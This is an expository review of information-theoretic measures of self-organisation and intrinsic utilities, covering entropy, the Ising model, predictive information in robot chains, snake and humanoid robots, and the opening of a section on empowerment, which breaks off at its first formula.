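# Information-theoretic measures of what a group gains from order: intrinsic and hybrid utility functions

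## What order, information and benefit mean in a group of interacting agents

Self-organisation is the rise of order in a system through local interactions, without specific instructions from outside. The usual example is a flock of starlings wheeling together with no leader, but robots in a swarm, atoms in a magnet and neurons in a brain can also self-organise. The physicist Hermann Haken, whose definition appears in *Thermodynamic Efficiency of Interactions in Self-Organizing Systems*, explained the word "specific" using a fluid heated evenly from below. The heat comes from outside, but it does not impose the hexagonal pattern that the fluid forms.

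Much of the research on self-organisation concerns how order arises, but a smaller body of work in robotics, artificial life and complexity science studies what the order is good for. Researchers in this area define a quantity in terms of probabilities and propose that the members of a group, or the group as a whole, behave as if they were maximising it. The quantity is an intrinsic utility if it depends only on the system's own sensing, acting and internal organisation, and a hybrid utility if it also includes a target or preferred outcome. For both kinds, the first question is who gains when a flock or swarm becomes more ordered, and in what units the gain can be measured without naming a task.

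### Energy as the unit

Biologists usually name a task when they describe the benefits of grouping. *Changing Flight and Flocking Dynamics of Homing Pigeons* lists better survival against predators, less effort in searching for mates and faster intake of food as typical benefits. Energy could be a common unit for all of these, but whether grouping saves energy can depend on whether one measures it per second or per journey. Bishop, Halsey and Askew (2025), in *Pigeons in a flock go cheap*, compared heart-rate records from ten pigeons that flew 6 km home in a flock with records from ten that flew home alone. The hearts of the flock birds beat faster, at 652 beats a minute against 621, which means that solo flight used about 10% less energy per unit of time. But the flock got home in 355 seconds and the solo birds took 435, so the flock birds used about 10% less energy over the whole journey.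 This was a pilot experiment with a single flock, and the exact percentages may not hold up.

The gain is also not shared equally among the members. In a simulated formation of six northern bald ibises, from *A minimal wake–vortex model explains formation flight of flapping birds*, the second bird gets the largest aerodynamic benefit. Sometimes the beneficiary is outside the group. *Collective order reorganizes dissipation and powers an active engine* (2026) describes a moving collective whose ordered motion drives a mechanical ratchet, so that energy which would otherwise dissipate does useful work. The ratchet's owner gains from that work, but the collective may not.

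Benefit can also be measured in information. Biologists began using information as a measure soon after Claude Shannon defined it in 1948. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* traces this use back to estimates of how much a honeybee's waggle dance or an ant's pheromone trail conveys about the direction of food. Polani (2009), in *Information*, proposed information as a general "currency of life", alongside ATP, the molecule cells use as a source of energy.

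### The information quantities

A small example can introduce the quantities that recur in this research. One bird can turn left or right, and a follower copies its turn nine times out of ten.

The entropy of a random variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits when the logarithm has base 2:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If a bird turns left or right with equal probability, the entropy of its turning direction is 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the bird turns left nine times in ten, and to zero if it always turns left.

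Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once $X$ is known:

$$H(Y\mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

If the first bird is equally likely to turn either way, so is the follower, and the follower's turn has an entropy of 1 bit. Seeing the first bird turn reduces an observer's uncertainty about the follower's turn to 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between these two, or in the words of Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, the "decrease of disorder" that one variable brings to another:

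$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

The mutual information between the two birds is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so we cannot tell from this number alone which bird is copying the other.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that a sender could achieve by choosing how often to use each input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

If the first bird turns left nine times in ten, the mutual information between the birds drops to 0.21 bits. The capacity stays at 0.53 bits, because it is the highest mutual information possible however often the first bird turns left, and the bird could still turn left and right equally often. A channel in which each of two inputs leads to its own output has a capacity of 1 bit, and a channel with only one possible output has a capacity of 0.

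The Kullback–Leibler divergence, finally, is the penalty for believing in a distribution $q$ when the true one is $p$:

$$D(p\parallel q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If a bird turns left nine times in ten, an observer who assumes that left and right turns are equally likely loses 0.53 bits per turn. An observer who assumes nine left turns in ten when the two are equally likely loses 0.74 bits per turn. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, because its value changes when the true and assumed probabilities are swapped.

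### Order as a fall in entropy

The configuration of a group is the arrangement of all its parts at one moment, and its configuration entropy is the uncertainty about that arrangement. Suppose 2,500 magnetic atoms can each point up or down. If they point at random and independently, the configuration entropy is 2,500 bits. If they all point the same way, and either way is equally likely, it is 1 bit: one look at a single atom settles the rest. The fall of 2,499 bits is the predictability gain, and "increased order" means exactly this, a fall in the entropy of the configuration. (Physicists use natural logarithms and multiply by Boltzmann's constant, which changes the units and nothing else.)

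The definition is precise, but it omits, among other things, where the order came from. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) proposes one minus normalised entropy as a measure of self-organisation, and acknowledges that the value is high whether local interactions produced the order or the environment imposed it. A platoon directed by a drill sergeant would therefore score as high as a flock whose order comes from the birds' local interactions.

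Gershenson (2024) points out in *Self-Organizing Systems* that the result also depends on what the observer records. Suppose every bird in a flock flies high, half heading north and half south, and a few minutes later every bird heads north, half flying high and half low. The entropy per bird has fallen from 1 bit to 0 for an observer who records only headings, risen from 0 to 1 bit for one who records only heights, and not changed for one who records both. Gershenson concludes that self-organisation is a way of describing systems, not a property they have by themselves. That conclusion may be stronger than the example requires, but anyone who reports a predictability gain must state which variables it refers to.

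In *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger object to defining organisation as low entropy. They argue that a very cold magnet has almost no entropy but no discernible organisation, while living things are clearly organised but never in low-entropy states. They propose measuring organisation by statistical complexity, which is the least information about a system's past needed to predict its future as well as possible. It is zero for complete disorder, because the past doesn't help prediction, and for complete order, because prediction requires no information about the past. They tested the measure on grids of 300 by 300 cells, each with one of four colours, where a cell moves on to the next colour once enough of its neighbours have it. Rules that produce rotating spiral waves scored highest, followed by turbulent patterns, with frozen blocks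 of colour and incoherent local flickering last. This is roughly how a person would rank the patterns by eye. The test covered only one family of toy models, but the cold magnet is a fair counterexample, so it is sensible to keep predictability gain as the meaning of "order" without assuming that more of it is better.

Real flocks give another reason for doubt about complete order, because a group can be highly ordered without being responsive. Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009), in *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, reconstructed the three-dimensional flight of 24 starling flocks over Rome, each with 122 to 4,268 birds. They measured order by polarisation, the length of the average of all the birds' unit direction vectors, which is 0 when the directions cancel out and 1 when all are parallel. It averaged 0.96. A group in which every bird follows one leader would also score close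 to 1, but it would respond badly to a falcon, because only the leader's reaction would influence the others. Cavagna and colleagues were struck by a pattern in the starlings' small deviations from the common direction. A starling interacts directly with about seven neighbours, yet its deviations were correlated with those of birds much further away, over a distance that grew in proportion to the size of the flock. They took this as the source of the flock's ability to react as one.

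### The perception-action loop

To say what an individual member gains, one needs a model of the member. The standard choice is the perception-action loop, the cycle in which the world affects an agent's sensors, the sensors its actions, and the actions the world. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer that compares most of the utilities in this field, set it out with four random variables at each time $t$:

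1. The state of the world $W_t$ determines, with some noise, the sensor state $S_t$. For a starling, $W_t$ includes the wind and the positions of the other birds, and $S_t$ is what the starling can see and feel of them.
2. The sensor state and the previous memory $M_{t-1}$ together produce the new memory $M_t$.
3. The agent picks an action $A_t$ on the basis of its memory. The rule for doing so, which may involve chance, is its policy.
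4. The action and the current world state together produce the next world state $W_{t+1}$, and the cycle starts again.

Each arrow in the loop is a conditional probability distribution. The arrows from world to sensor and from action to world represent the agent's embodiment, meaning the sensors, actuators and physical couplings that determine what it can perceive and do. An agent can change its policy, but it cannot change its embodiment in the short run. Many studies simplify the loop further by dropping the memory, so that the action depends only on the current sensor state.

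Each member of a group has its own loop, and the other members are part of its world. When one bird turns, its action affects $W_{t+1}$ and so reaches its neighbours' sensors a step later. No variable in any member's loop represents the flock as a whole, so coordination that arises in such a model counts as self-organised.

### The Ising model

The simplest collective with a sharp change from disorder to order is the two-dimensional Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Each site of a square grid holds a spin $\sigma$ that is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and each spin interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. The energy of a configuration is

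$$\mathcal{H} = -J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle}\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. An aligned pair contributes $-J$ and a misaligned pair $+J$, so for positive $J$ alignment is cheaper. In thermal equilibrium a configuration has a probability proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{H}/kT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. With $kT$ set to 1, the coupling strength $J$ is the only quantity left to vary. It is the control parameter, the one whose value decides whether the system is ordered.

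The value of $J$ determines how strongly a spin tends to align with its neighbours. If all four neighbours point up, the spin's energy is $-4J$ when it points up and $+4J$ when it points down, so the odds in favour of up are $e^{8J}$ to 1. At $J = 0.1$ the odds are about 2 to 1, and the spin still points down nearly a third of the time. At $J = 1$ they are about 3,000 to 1.

One might expect order to creep in gradually between these values. In a large lattice it does not. Below a critical coupling the up and down spins balance and the magnetisation (the average spin) is zero; above it one direction wins and the magnetisation grows continuously from zero. The exact value, which Chen and Prokopenko (2026), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of self-organisation in nonequilibrium steady states*, restate, is

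$$J_c = \frac{\ln(1+\sqrt{2})}{2} \approx 0.4407$$

At this point a spin with four upward neighbours is only about 34 times as likely to point up as down, yet this is enough for agreement to spread across the whole grid. According to *Emergence* (2025), it took decades of debate to establish, with the Ising model, that short-range interactions can lead to long-range order.

At the critical point, the correlation length, which is the distance over which a fluctuation at one site affects others, grows without limit in an infinite lattice and reaches the size of the system in a finite one. Patterns look alike at every magnification because no length is typical any more. The susceptibility, which is the change in magnetisation per unit of applied magnetic field, also diverges, so a tiny change in the field can change the magnetisation of a large part of the lattice. This sensitivity could help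 a group of animals detect a predator earlier. However, in the 2024 preprint of their primer, Chen and Prokopenko note that a swarm which becomes more predictable by adjusting how strongly its members align may also become more sensitive to changes in that alignment, so that a small change can break up the coherent motion.

Cavagna and colleagues suggested that starling flocks behave as critical systems, but later work makes it hard to accept that they are critical in the sense that a magnet can be. A flock is very strongly ordered, whereas a magnet near its critical point is only weakly ordered. According to *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021), closeness to an ordering transition therefore cannot explain the long-range correlations in the birds' speeds, though the correlations themselves are not in dispute. This matters for any attempt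 to show that a utility drives groups to criticality, because the best-known biological example is contested.

The Ising model can also serve as a population of agents, in a loose sense of the word. In Chen and Prokopenko's reading, the world is the magnetisation of the lattice, a site's sensor state is the energy it shares with its four neighbours, and its action is to flip or stay. A spin doesn't choose its action, since $J$ and the temperature fix its chance of flipping. But $J$ itself can vary, so it is useful to ask where it would end up if it evolved with a particular utility as its measure of fitness. The active Ising model is closer to a flock, because its spins sit on particles that hop preferentially left or right according to their spin. Under some conditions the particles gather into a band that travels across the grid.

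### Intrinsic and hybrid utilities

Chen and Prokopenko divide the informational utilities into two categories. Purely intrinsic utilities, such as predictive information and empowerment, measure how much a system benefits from its own organisation, independently of external rewards and objectives. Hybrid utilities also include an external target or preference. Chen and Prokopenko give the example of free-energy minimisation, in which the agent's model of the world also encodes what the agent would like to happen.

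Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) draw the line differently. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, they describe active inference, the theory of action that goes with free-energy minimisation, as independent of extrinsic rewards at its core, and they treat its objective as one intrinsic motivation among several. The disagreement is partly over whether a preference built into the agent is still external. Aubret and colleagues base the distinction on why an agent acts, not on where the reward is located. A pupil who does mathematics for the grade rather than out of interest is extrinsically motivated, even though the desire for the grade is in the pupil's head. By that test, a preference for particular outcomes makes a measure hybrid even if the preference is built into the agent, so Chen and Prokopenko's line seems the better one.

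They also call information-theoretic utilities "universal and domain-invariant". The formulas take only probabilities, so relabelling "left" and "right" as "rich" and "poor" does not change the number of bits. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) list three properties that such a utility should have. It should be local, so that an agent can compute it from the dynamics around it without knowing the whole system. It should be universal, applying to anything with a probabilistic description; their examples are money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar concentration around a bacterium. It should also be independent of any task. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) makes the same point for control problems, where the transition probabilities between agent and environment determine the utility and nobody has to specify a reward.

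Only the formula is universal, though. Researchers still have to choose which variables count as sensors and actions and how many steps ahead to look, and Salge and colleagues allow for "minor niche-dependent parameters". A number of bits is also not automatically a benefit. *The Physics of Life* (2025) points out that information measures usefully describe many non-living systems, whereas organisms actively use information to stay viable. One can compute all of these utilities for a magnet, even though it has nothing at stake. For the bits to count as a benefit to a living thing, they must be linked to its survival. In the case of empowerment, Salge and colleagues hypothesize that having many options is a proxy for being prepared, which is in turn a proxy for future fitness.

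This work has produced five positions. Proponents of predictive information hold that an agent does well when what it will sense is varied but predictable from what it has already sensed. Proponents of empowerment hold that an agent does well when its actions could make a large and perceptible difference to what it senses later. On the free-energy view, an agent acts to keep its sensory data unsurprising under a model that also contains the outcomes it prefers. Proponents of thermodynamic efficiency consider the group as a whole and divide its gain in predictability by the work needed to change the control parameter. According to *Generalising thermodynamic efficiency of interactions* (2025), this ratio peaks or diverges at phase transitions. Sceptics argue that groups can become ordered without maximising anything, for instance through self-organised criticality, in which slow driving and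 fast release bring a system to its critical point whether or not the agents benefit.

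## Predictive information: the case for making one's own future rich and predictable

An animal takes time to act on what it senses. By the time a starling has responded to a neighbour's turn, the neighbour has moved, so seeing the turn helps only if it indicates where the neighbour will be. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby build their theory on this delay in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. Sense data can guide an action only as far as they are informative about the world at the moment of the action, so "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism". The paper also shows that most information is nonpredictive. The total information in an irregular data stream grows in proportion to the time spent watching it, but the information about the future grows more slowly, so its share shrinks towards zero.

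Their name for the useful part is predictive information, the mutual information between the past and the future of a data stream. For an agent the stream is its own sensor states:

$$I(S_{\text{past}};S_{\text{future}}) = H(S_{\text{future}}) - H(S_{\text{future}}\mid S_{\text{past}})$$

$H(S_{\text{future}})$ measures the diversity of what the agent will sense, and $H(S_{\text{future}}\mid S_{\text{past}})$ measures the unpredictability that remains once the agent knows its past. A high score therefore requires a future that is varied but predictable from the past.

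Bialek and colleagues use predictive information to describe data streams, not to guide an agent's actions. Roboticists, including Nihat Ay, Ralf Der, Georg Martius and Keyan Zahedi, turned it into a utility function, reasoning that a robot's actions shape its sensor stream and can therefore increase the stream's predictive information. Using it as a utility needs a separate argument. A gazelle benefits from detecting whatever predicts a lion's movements, but this doesn't give it a reason to make its encounters with lions more varied.

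The roboticists argue for predictive information as a guide to learning before there is any task. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, compare this learning to the babbling of infants, who find out what their bodies can do by moving their faces and limbs at random. A robot with high predictive information has to drive its sensors through many different states using actions with foreseeable consequences, which is roughly what such practice should involve. *Information-driven self-organization* (2011) adds an evolutionary reason, which is that living beings process information and doing it well should be an advantage. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) provided early empirical support in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*. They measured predictive information for a two-wheeled robot in an arena with obstacles and found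 that it peaked when the robot both explored and remained sensitive to its surroundings.

### A sensor with two states

Suppose a sensor reads either 0 or 1 and keeps its current reading at each step with probability $p$. If $p$ is less than 1, the sensor spends half its time in each state, so the diversity is 1 bit. The unpredictability is the entropy of whether the reading stays the same or switches, and the predictive information is the diversity minus the unpredictability.

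| Sensor | Diversity (bits) | Unpredictability (bits) | Predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss ($p = 0.5$) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Usually keeps its reading ($p = 0.9$) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Strict alternation ($p = 0$) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measure can give a high score to a sensor that rarely changes. At $p = 0.99$ the sensor changes once in a hundred steps on average, and the score is 0.92 bits. As changes become rarer, the score rises towards 1 bit, and it drops to zero only if they stop entirely. Supporters often say that the measure favours a regime between order and chaos, which is true of the two zeros in the table but can mislead about sensors that are almost constant.

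The table also shows that this utility differs from order in the sense of predictability gain, because it requires coordinated change. If every bird in a flock always flies north, the configuration entropy of the headings is zero, and so is the predictive information of a bird that senses only its neighbours' headings. If the flock turns together through all directions in a regular way, that bird's predictive information is high.

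The metronome in the last row has the highest score in the table, which is awkward for the theory because a metronome is so dull. No two-state sensor whose next reading depends only on its current one can score higher.

Part of the answer is that this limit rises with the number of states. A sensor of the same kind that has sixteen states but alternates between two of them scores 1 bit out of a possible 4. To reach 4, it would have to visit all sixteen equally often in a predictable order. Bialek and colleagues give a more general answer. A purely periodic signal carries only a finite amount of predictive information, because once an observer knows the phase there is nothing more to learn. Signals with longer periods carry more, so a metronome, whose period is short, carries very little. Predictive information grows without limit in processes whose rules an observer can go on learning. If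 the rules have $K$ unknown parameters, it is about $\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N$ bits after $N$ observations, or 10 bits for two parameters and a thousand observations. It also diverges at critical points, where events in the distant past still affect the best prediction.

Unfortunately, this defends a quantity that robots don't maximise. No robot can sample its entire past and future, so Zahedi and colleagues replace them with two consecutive sensor states:

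$$I(S_t;S_{t+1})$$

The one-step measure equals the full predictive information if the next sensor state depends only on the current one. Otherwise the two can differ greatly, and Zahedi and colleagues concede that their one-step measure will not come close to the full value. For example, a sensor that repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 has a full predictive information of 2 bits, since the pattern has four phases. But its one-step value is zero, because 0 and 1 are each followed equally often by a 0 and a 1. The metronome has a simpler pattern, yet its one-step value is 1 bit. The objection therefore holds against the measure used in practice, at least for coarse sensors. Whether maximizing that measure leads real bodies to do something more interesting than ticking is an empirical question.

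### The learning rule

To raise its score, an agent must know how its policy affects the sequence of its sensor states. It can't observe the world's workings directly, so Zahedi and colleagues give it a world model $\delta(s'\mid s,a)$, an estimate of the probability that sensor state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in sensor state $s$. Together with the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ and the frequency $p(s)$ of each sensor state, this is enough to compute the joint distribution of consecutive states:

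$$p(s,s') = \sum_a p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\delta(s'\mid s,a)$$

The agent starts with uniform distributions and repeats three operations at every step:

1. It counts the current sensor state and updates $p(s)$.
2. It counts which sensor state followed the last combination of state and action, and updates $\delta$.
3. It shifts the policy slightly towards actions that increase the predictive information.

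The shift at step $n$ is

$$\Delta\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi(a\mid s)\Big(F(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)F(s,a')\Big)$$

$$F(s,a) = p(s)\sum_{s'}\delta(s'\mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s)}{p(s')}$$

The logarithm is large when $s'$ is much more common after $s$ than in general. An action therefore has a high $F$ if it tends to produce sensor states that are characteristic of the situation the agent was in. Actions with an above-average $F$ become more probable and the rest become less so, just as fitter types spread through a population in models of evolution.

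The rule is a form of gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of steepest improvement, but it uses an unusual measure of distance. Under an ordinary gradient, a change in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 counts the same as one from 0.01 to 0.02. Zahedi and colleagues use the natural gradient, which measures a change by how easily it would show up in data, so the second change counts as much larger. They simplify the derivation by ignoring that a new policy also changes how often each sensor state occurs.

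Here, predictive information alone drives the robot, without any specified reward. Other researchers have combined the two.

### Chains of robots that do not communicate

Zahedi and colleagues tested the rule in a physics simulator on chains of one, three and five robots in an empty square arena with 8-metre sides. Each robot was a disc 10 cm across with two independently driven wheels, and hinges joined it to its neighbours. A controller could set a wheel's desired speed, and its only input was the wheel's actual speed, with both speeds sorted into four bins. Controllers could get information about each other only through the hinges, because a robot dragged by its neighbours has wheels that turn at a different speed from the one set. Each run lasted a million steps at ten steps a second, or more than a day of simulated time.

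They compared two arrangements. In one, a single controller per robot handled both wheels and maximised the predictive information of the pair. In the other, every wheel had its own controller, which maximised the predictive information of that wheel alone. A wheel can score at most 2 bits and a pair at most 4, so the raw scores are not comparable. Zahedi and colleagues therefore recomputed the score per robot from the recorded wheel speeds, this time with thirty bins per wheel and an upper limit of 9.81 bits:

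| Robots in the chain | One controller per robot (bits) | One controller per wheel (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

The rule increased predictive information in all six configurations, and the simpler controllers did better at every length.

The researchers measured coordination separately, using a chain's roaming as an indirect sign of it, because a chain can travel only if most of its robots pull the same way. They divided the arena into 400 squares, recorded which square the middle robot was in, and computed the entropy of its position, both for the whole run and within a sliding window of 1,000 steps. All the chains eventually covered the whole arena. The chain of five with a controller per wheel was the quickest to explore well, followed by the chain of three with a controller per wheel. The single robot with a controller per wheel took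 much longer to reach a comparable level, and all the configurations with one controller per robot did worse than their counterparts with one per wheel.

Higher predictive information does not always come with better exploration. The single robot had by far the highest predictive information, because no neighbour disturbed the relation between its commands and its wheel speeds, but it explored more slowly than the chains. Zahedi and colleagues say that one cannot draw conclusions about behaviour from an increase in predictive information alone, and that one has to watch the robot.

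The single robot also tests the metronome objection. With a separate controller for each wheel, it reached 1.80 of the possible 2 bits by oscillating. When a wheel was turning at full speed, its controller commanded a slower speed or reverse. Inertia prevented a sudden change, so the wheel only slowed to half speed, at which point the controller commanded full speed again with a probability of 0.95. In the remaining cases the wheel changed direction. All four speed bins occurred often, and each one nearly determined the next. Most of the score thus came from jitter in wheel speed, as one would expect from the objection. Unlike a metronome, though, the robot also drove straight for stretches, turned from time to time and eventually covered the arena.

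### Why longer chains and simpler controllers did better

The learned policy explains the effect of length. In the chain of three, a wheel at full speed kept its direction with a probability of about 0.6. To reverse the chain, the four wheels of two robots had to switch direction together, and Zahedi and colleagues estimated the chance of this at about $0.4^4$, or 2.6%. If only one wheel's controller switched, the rest of the chain dragged the wheel along. Its sensor reading did not change, so the controller would probably return to the original direction at the next step.

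Their estimate is for one particular pair of robots. If wheels switch independently and any two of the three robots are enough to change the chain's course, the chance rises to about 7%. The same calculation for three robots out of five gives about 3%. A longer chain therefore still holds its course for longer, because the hinges in effect make it follow the majority, and more robots have to switch to form one.

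This explanation raises a doubt about how much of the coordination is due to predictive information, because any wheels that tend to keep their direction, for whatever reason, would coordinate through the hinges. *Embodied robots driven by self-organized environmental feedback* (2019) describes snake-like robots in which a single neuron drives each wheel in a self-sustaining cycle of sensing and acting, and the wheels coordinate only through their mechanical coupling. Zahedi and colleagues used the learning rule in every controller, so their experiments don't separate its contribution from that of the hinges. An earlier study by Der, Güttler and Ay comes closer to doing so. They ran a chain of five robots with fixed controllers at many parameter settings, calculated predictive information afterwards, and found that it was high at the settings where the robots coordinated well. Predictive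 information is therefore a good indicator of coordination in this kind of body, though not necessarily the cause.

The advantage of simpler controllers is more surprising, because a combined controller for both wheels can do anything that two separate controllers can. Zahedi and colleagues checked whether the combined controller had failed to find the better policy. They built one from the two controllers that the single robot had learned for its wheels and let it learn for another million steps. Its policy hardly changed, and its score stayed at the maximum. So the better policy was available to the combined controller, but learning from scratch had got stuck at an inferior one. Changing the learning rate did not help. They suggest, but have not proved, that the restricted set of policies contains fewer inferior policies where learning can get stuck.

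The finding that less control gives more coordination is therefore about the search rather than the utility. It also depends on how finely each robot perceives its own speed, since robots with more than eight bins per wheel coordinated less well than robots with four.

### Robots with many joints

The counting method becomes impractical for a body with many joints, since the tables of states and actions grow too large. It also assumes that the statistics of the sensor stream settle down, which is the opposite of what one wants from a robot that keeps trying new things. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, addressed both problems with time-local predictive information. They take the sensor state a few steps ago as given and ask how much consecutive states reveal about each other within that short window. If prediction errors are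 small and follow a bell curve, the result is

$$I^{\tau} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|D|$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the window, $|\Sigma|$ measures the spread of the sensor states around their predicted course, and $|D|$ measures the spread of the prediction errors in a single step. These terms again stand for diversity and unpredictability.

The learning rule then drops the term for unpredictability. Martius and colleagues justify this by saying that simple controllers produce predictable behaviour anyway, so the noise hardly depends on the controller. That may be reasonable for their robots, but the remaining rule only increases diversity, by amplifying small fluctuations until the current behaviour becomes unstable. Predictability comes from the body and the simplicity of the controller, so the experiments test only the diversity term of the utility.

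Their most striking robot is the ARMBAND, a flexible ring with 18 motorised joints. Each joint is controlled by a single neuron that senses only that joint's position. The motors were kept too weak to hold the ring in a circle, because a circular ring would roll at the slightest push. The ring made no substantial progress with any of the fixed controller settings the researchers tried, but it began to roll when they let the neurons adapt fast enough. They measured the distance it covered in ten minutes, with ten runs for each speed of adaptation, and found a clear threshold speed. The ring climbed over obstacles and reversed when it hit a wall. It stopped when they switched the adaptation off and started again when they switched it back on.

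This is better evidence than the wheeled chains, because here the mechanical coupling was not enough by itself. It also shows order without instructions, since 18 controllers that share no information produce one coherent movement. Other researchers had evolved a controller to roll the same robot in a chosen direction, which took many generations and a measure of success designed for the task.

Martius and colleagues also simulated a humanoid with 17 joints, this time with one controller for the whole body. They put it on flat ground, on a bungee cord, on a high bar and in a narrow pit. In each environment, they ran it for 40 minutes from each of three slightly different starting poses. The controller's settings clustered by environment, with those from the pit furthest from the rest, so the same rule had led to different behaviour in each place. On the bungee cord, a few combinations of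 joint movements accounted for nearly all the motion over short periods. Over longer periods, it took more combinations, because the robot kept moving from one simple pattern to another.

None of these patterns lasts, because the rule destabilises whatever the robot is doing. A robot may find a useful gait and then abandon it. Martius and colleagues call the process exploration rather than learning, "since actually nothing is learnt", and suggest that a second level of learning could pick out the useful patterns. Later robotics papers are less enthusiastic about the method. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015) reports smooth and coordinated behaviour in six-legged and humanoid robots from a simplified version of the rule, but notes that maximising predictive information also leads to behaviour that uses as many dimensions as the body allows. *Self-organized control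 for musculoskeletal robots* (2016) describes the results of maximising predictive information as less coordinated than those of its own, similar method.

The method works outside simulators. Martius, Jahn and colleagues, in *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization*, ran it on a physical robot for the first time. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 24 people interact with a small rolling robot. The participants rated the robot as warmer when it maximised predictive information than when it merely reacted to them. That is a kind of benefit, but it depends on how people see the robot and is little evidence of what the robot gains.

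### A snake evolved for coordination

So far each controller has maximised the predictive information of its own sensors. A designer can also compute predictive information for a whole body and use evolution to select for it. Prokopenko, Gerasimov and Tanev (2006) did this in *Evolving Spatiotemporal Coordination in a Modular Robotic System* with Snakebot, a simulated robot without sensors, made of a chain of spherical segments. Each joint has one actuator for horizontal movement and one for vertical. Earlier researchers had evolved Snakebot for speed alone, which produced a sidewinding gait. Prokopenko and colleagues wanted to know whether a measure that does not include speed could replace speed as the selection criterion.

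They used excess entropy, another name for predictive information, and extended it over space as well as time:

$$E_2 = \sum_{d_s}\sum_{d_t}\left(K_2^{d_s d_t} - K_2\right)$$

Here $K_2^{d_s d_t}$ estimates how irregular the joint angles look to an observer who sees only $d_s$ neighbouring actuators for $d_t$ steps, and $K_2$ is the irregularity that remains however much the observer sees. Structured movement looks irregular until the observer sees enough actuators for enough steps, which makes the sum large. The sum estimates how much information the past of one group of actuators gives about the future of another.

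In each generation, the highest-scoring snakes out of 200 became parents. Over a few dozen generations the joint angles grew more regular, and the winners could travel. One crossed ground with obstacles three times as high as its segments and squeezed through a corridor two segments wide. It kept moving at half its normal speed when every third segment was disabled.

Prokopenko and colleagues found that all the fast snakes in their experiment were well coordinated, but some well-coordinated snakes were slow. They argue that a slow, coordinated gait can be better for a snake trapped among obstacles. The link between coordination and speed is partly a result of the experiment's setup. The formulas that evolution could combine into a gait included sine and cosine, so rhythm was there from the start and selection only had to arrange it along the body.

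When some of the robot's segments were disabled, a version of the measure that divides by the remaining irregularity rose roughly in proportion to the number disabled, apparently because the working segments had to coordinate more closely. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that a robot could use this to diagnose its own faults. But it also means that a robot can score higher when it is worse off by any ordinary standard.

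### Predictive information and fitness

*The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (Adami, 2011) reviews the best theoretical link between predictive information and survival, which comes from work by Rivoire and Leibler. Rivoire and Leibler modelled populations that respond to a changing environment and found that, under fairly general assumptions, a population grows fastest when its members extract as much information from the environment as possible. Adami equates this information with a variant of predictive information that relates an agent's sensors to its actions rather than to its later sensor states.

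The result requires that all agents perceive the environment in the same way and that all their information comes through their senses. It fails for agents with memory. An agent that has memorized a route can walk it in the dark, and its actions will be right but unrelated to what it senses, so its fitness is high and its predictive information low. Adami describes an experiment by Edlund and colleagues that tested this in simulated agents, which evolved over 50,000 generations to get through a maze that requires memory. Across 64 runs, a measure of integrated information tracked fitness best, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and predictive information did worse. Integrated information captures how much a network processes as a whole beyond what its parts process separately.

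Chen and Prokopenko report that researchers have so far maximised predictive information only in agents without memory, though they see no obstacle in principle to including it. This limits the case more than the metronome does, because most animals that live in groups have memories. Chen and Prokopenko also note that the group may look random when every individual maximises its own score, so individuals can gain without the group appearing ordered. In recent group experiments, agents have maximised empowerment instead. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock.

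## Empowerment: the case for keeping influence over one's own future

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, whereas predictive information depends on what it actually does. A robot that stands still therefore has zero predictive information, however capable it is. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) illustrates empowerment with Othello, where a player should, other things being equal, prefer positions that leave more moves available.

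Salge and colleagues support the hypothesis that having options favours survival with an argument about evolution. Natural selection gives sparse feedback and can't have prepared an animal separately for every situation, but it may have equipped the animal with a general sense of which situations are good to be in. That sense would guide the animal at every step, long before it faces death. They acknowledge that work on empowerment has not yet settled whether the hypothesis is true. One test they suggest is to evolve simulated agents for some other objective and check whether their empowerment rises.

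### Counting the futures an agent can reach

The $n$-step empowerment of an agent is the capacity of the channel from its next $n$ actions to what its sensors read afterwards:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;S_{t+n})$$

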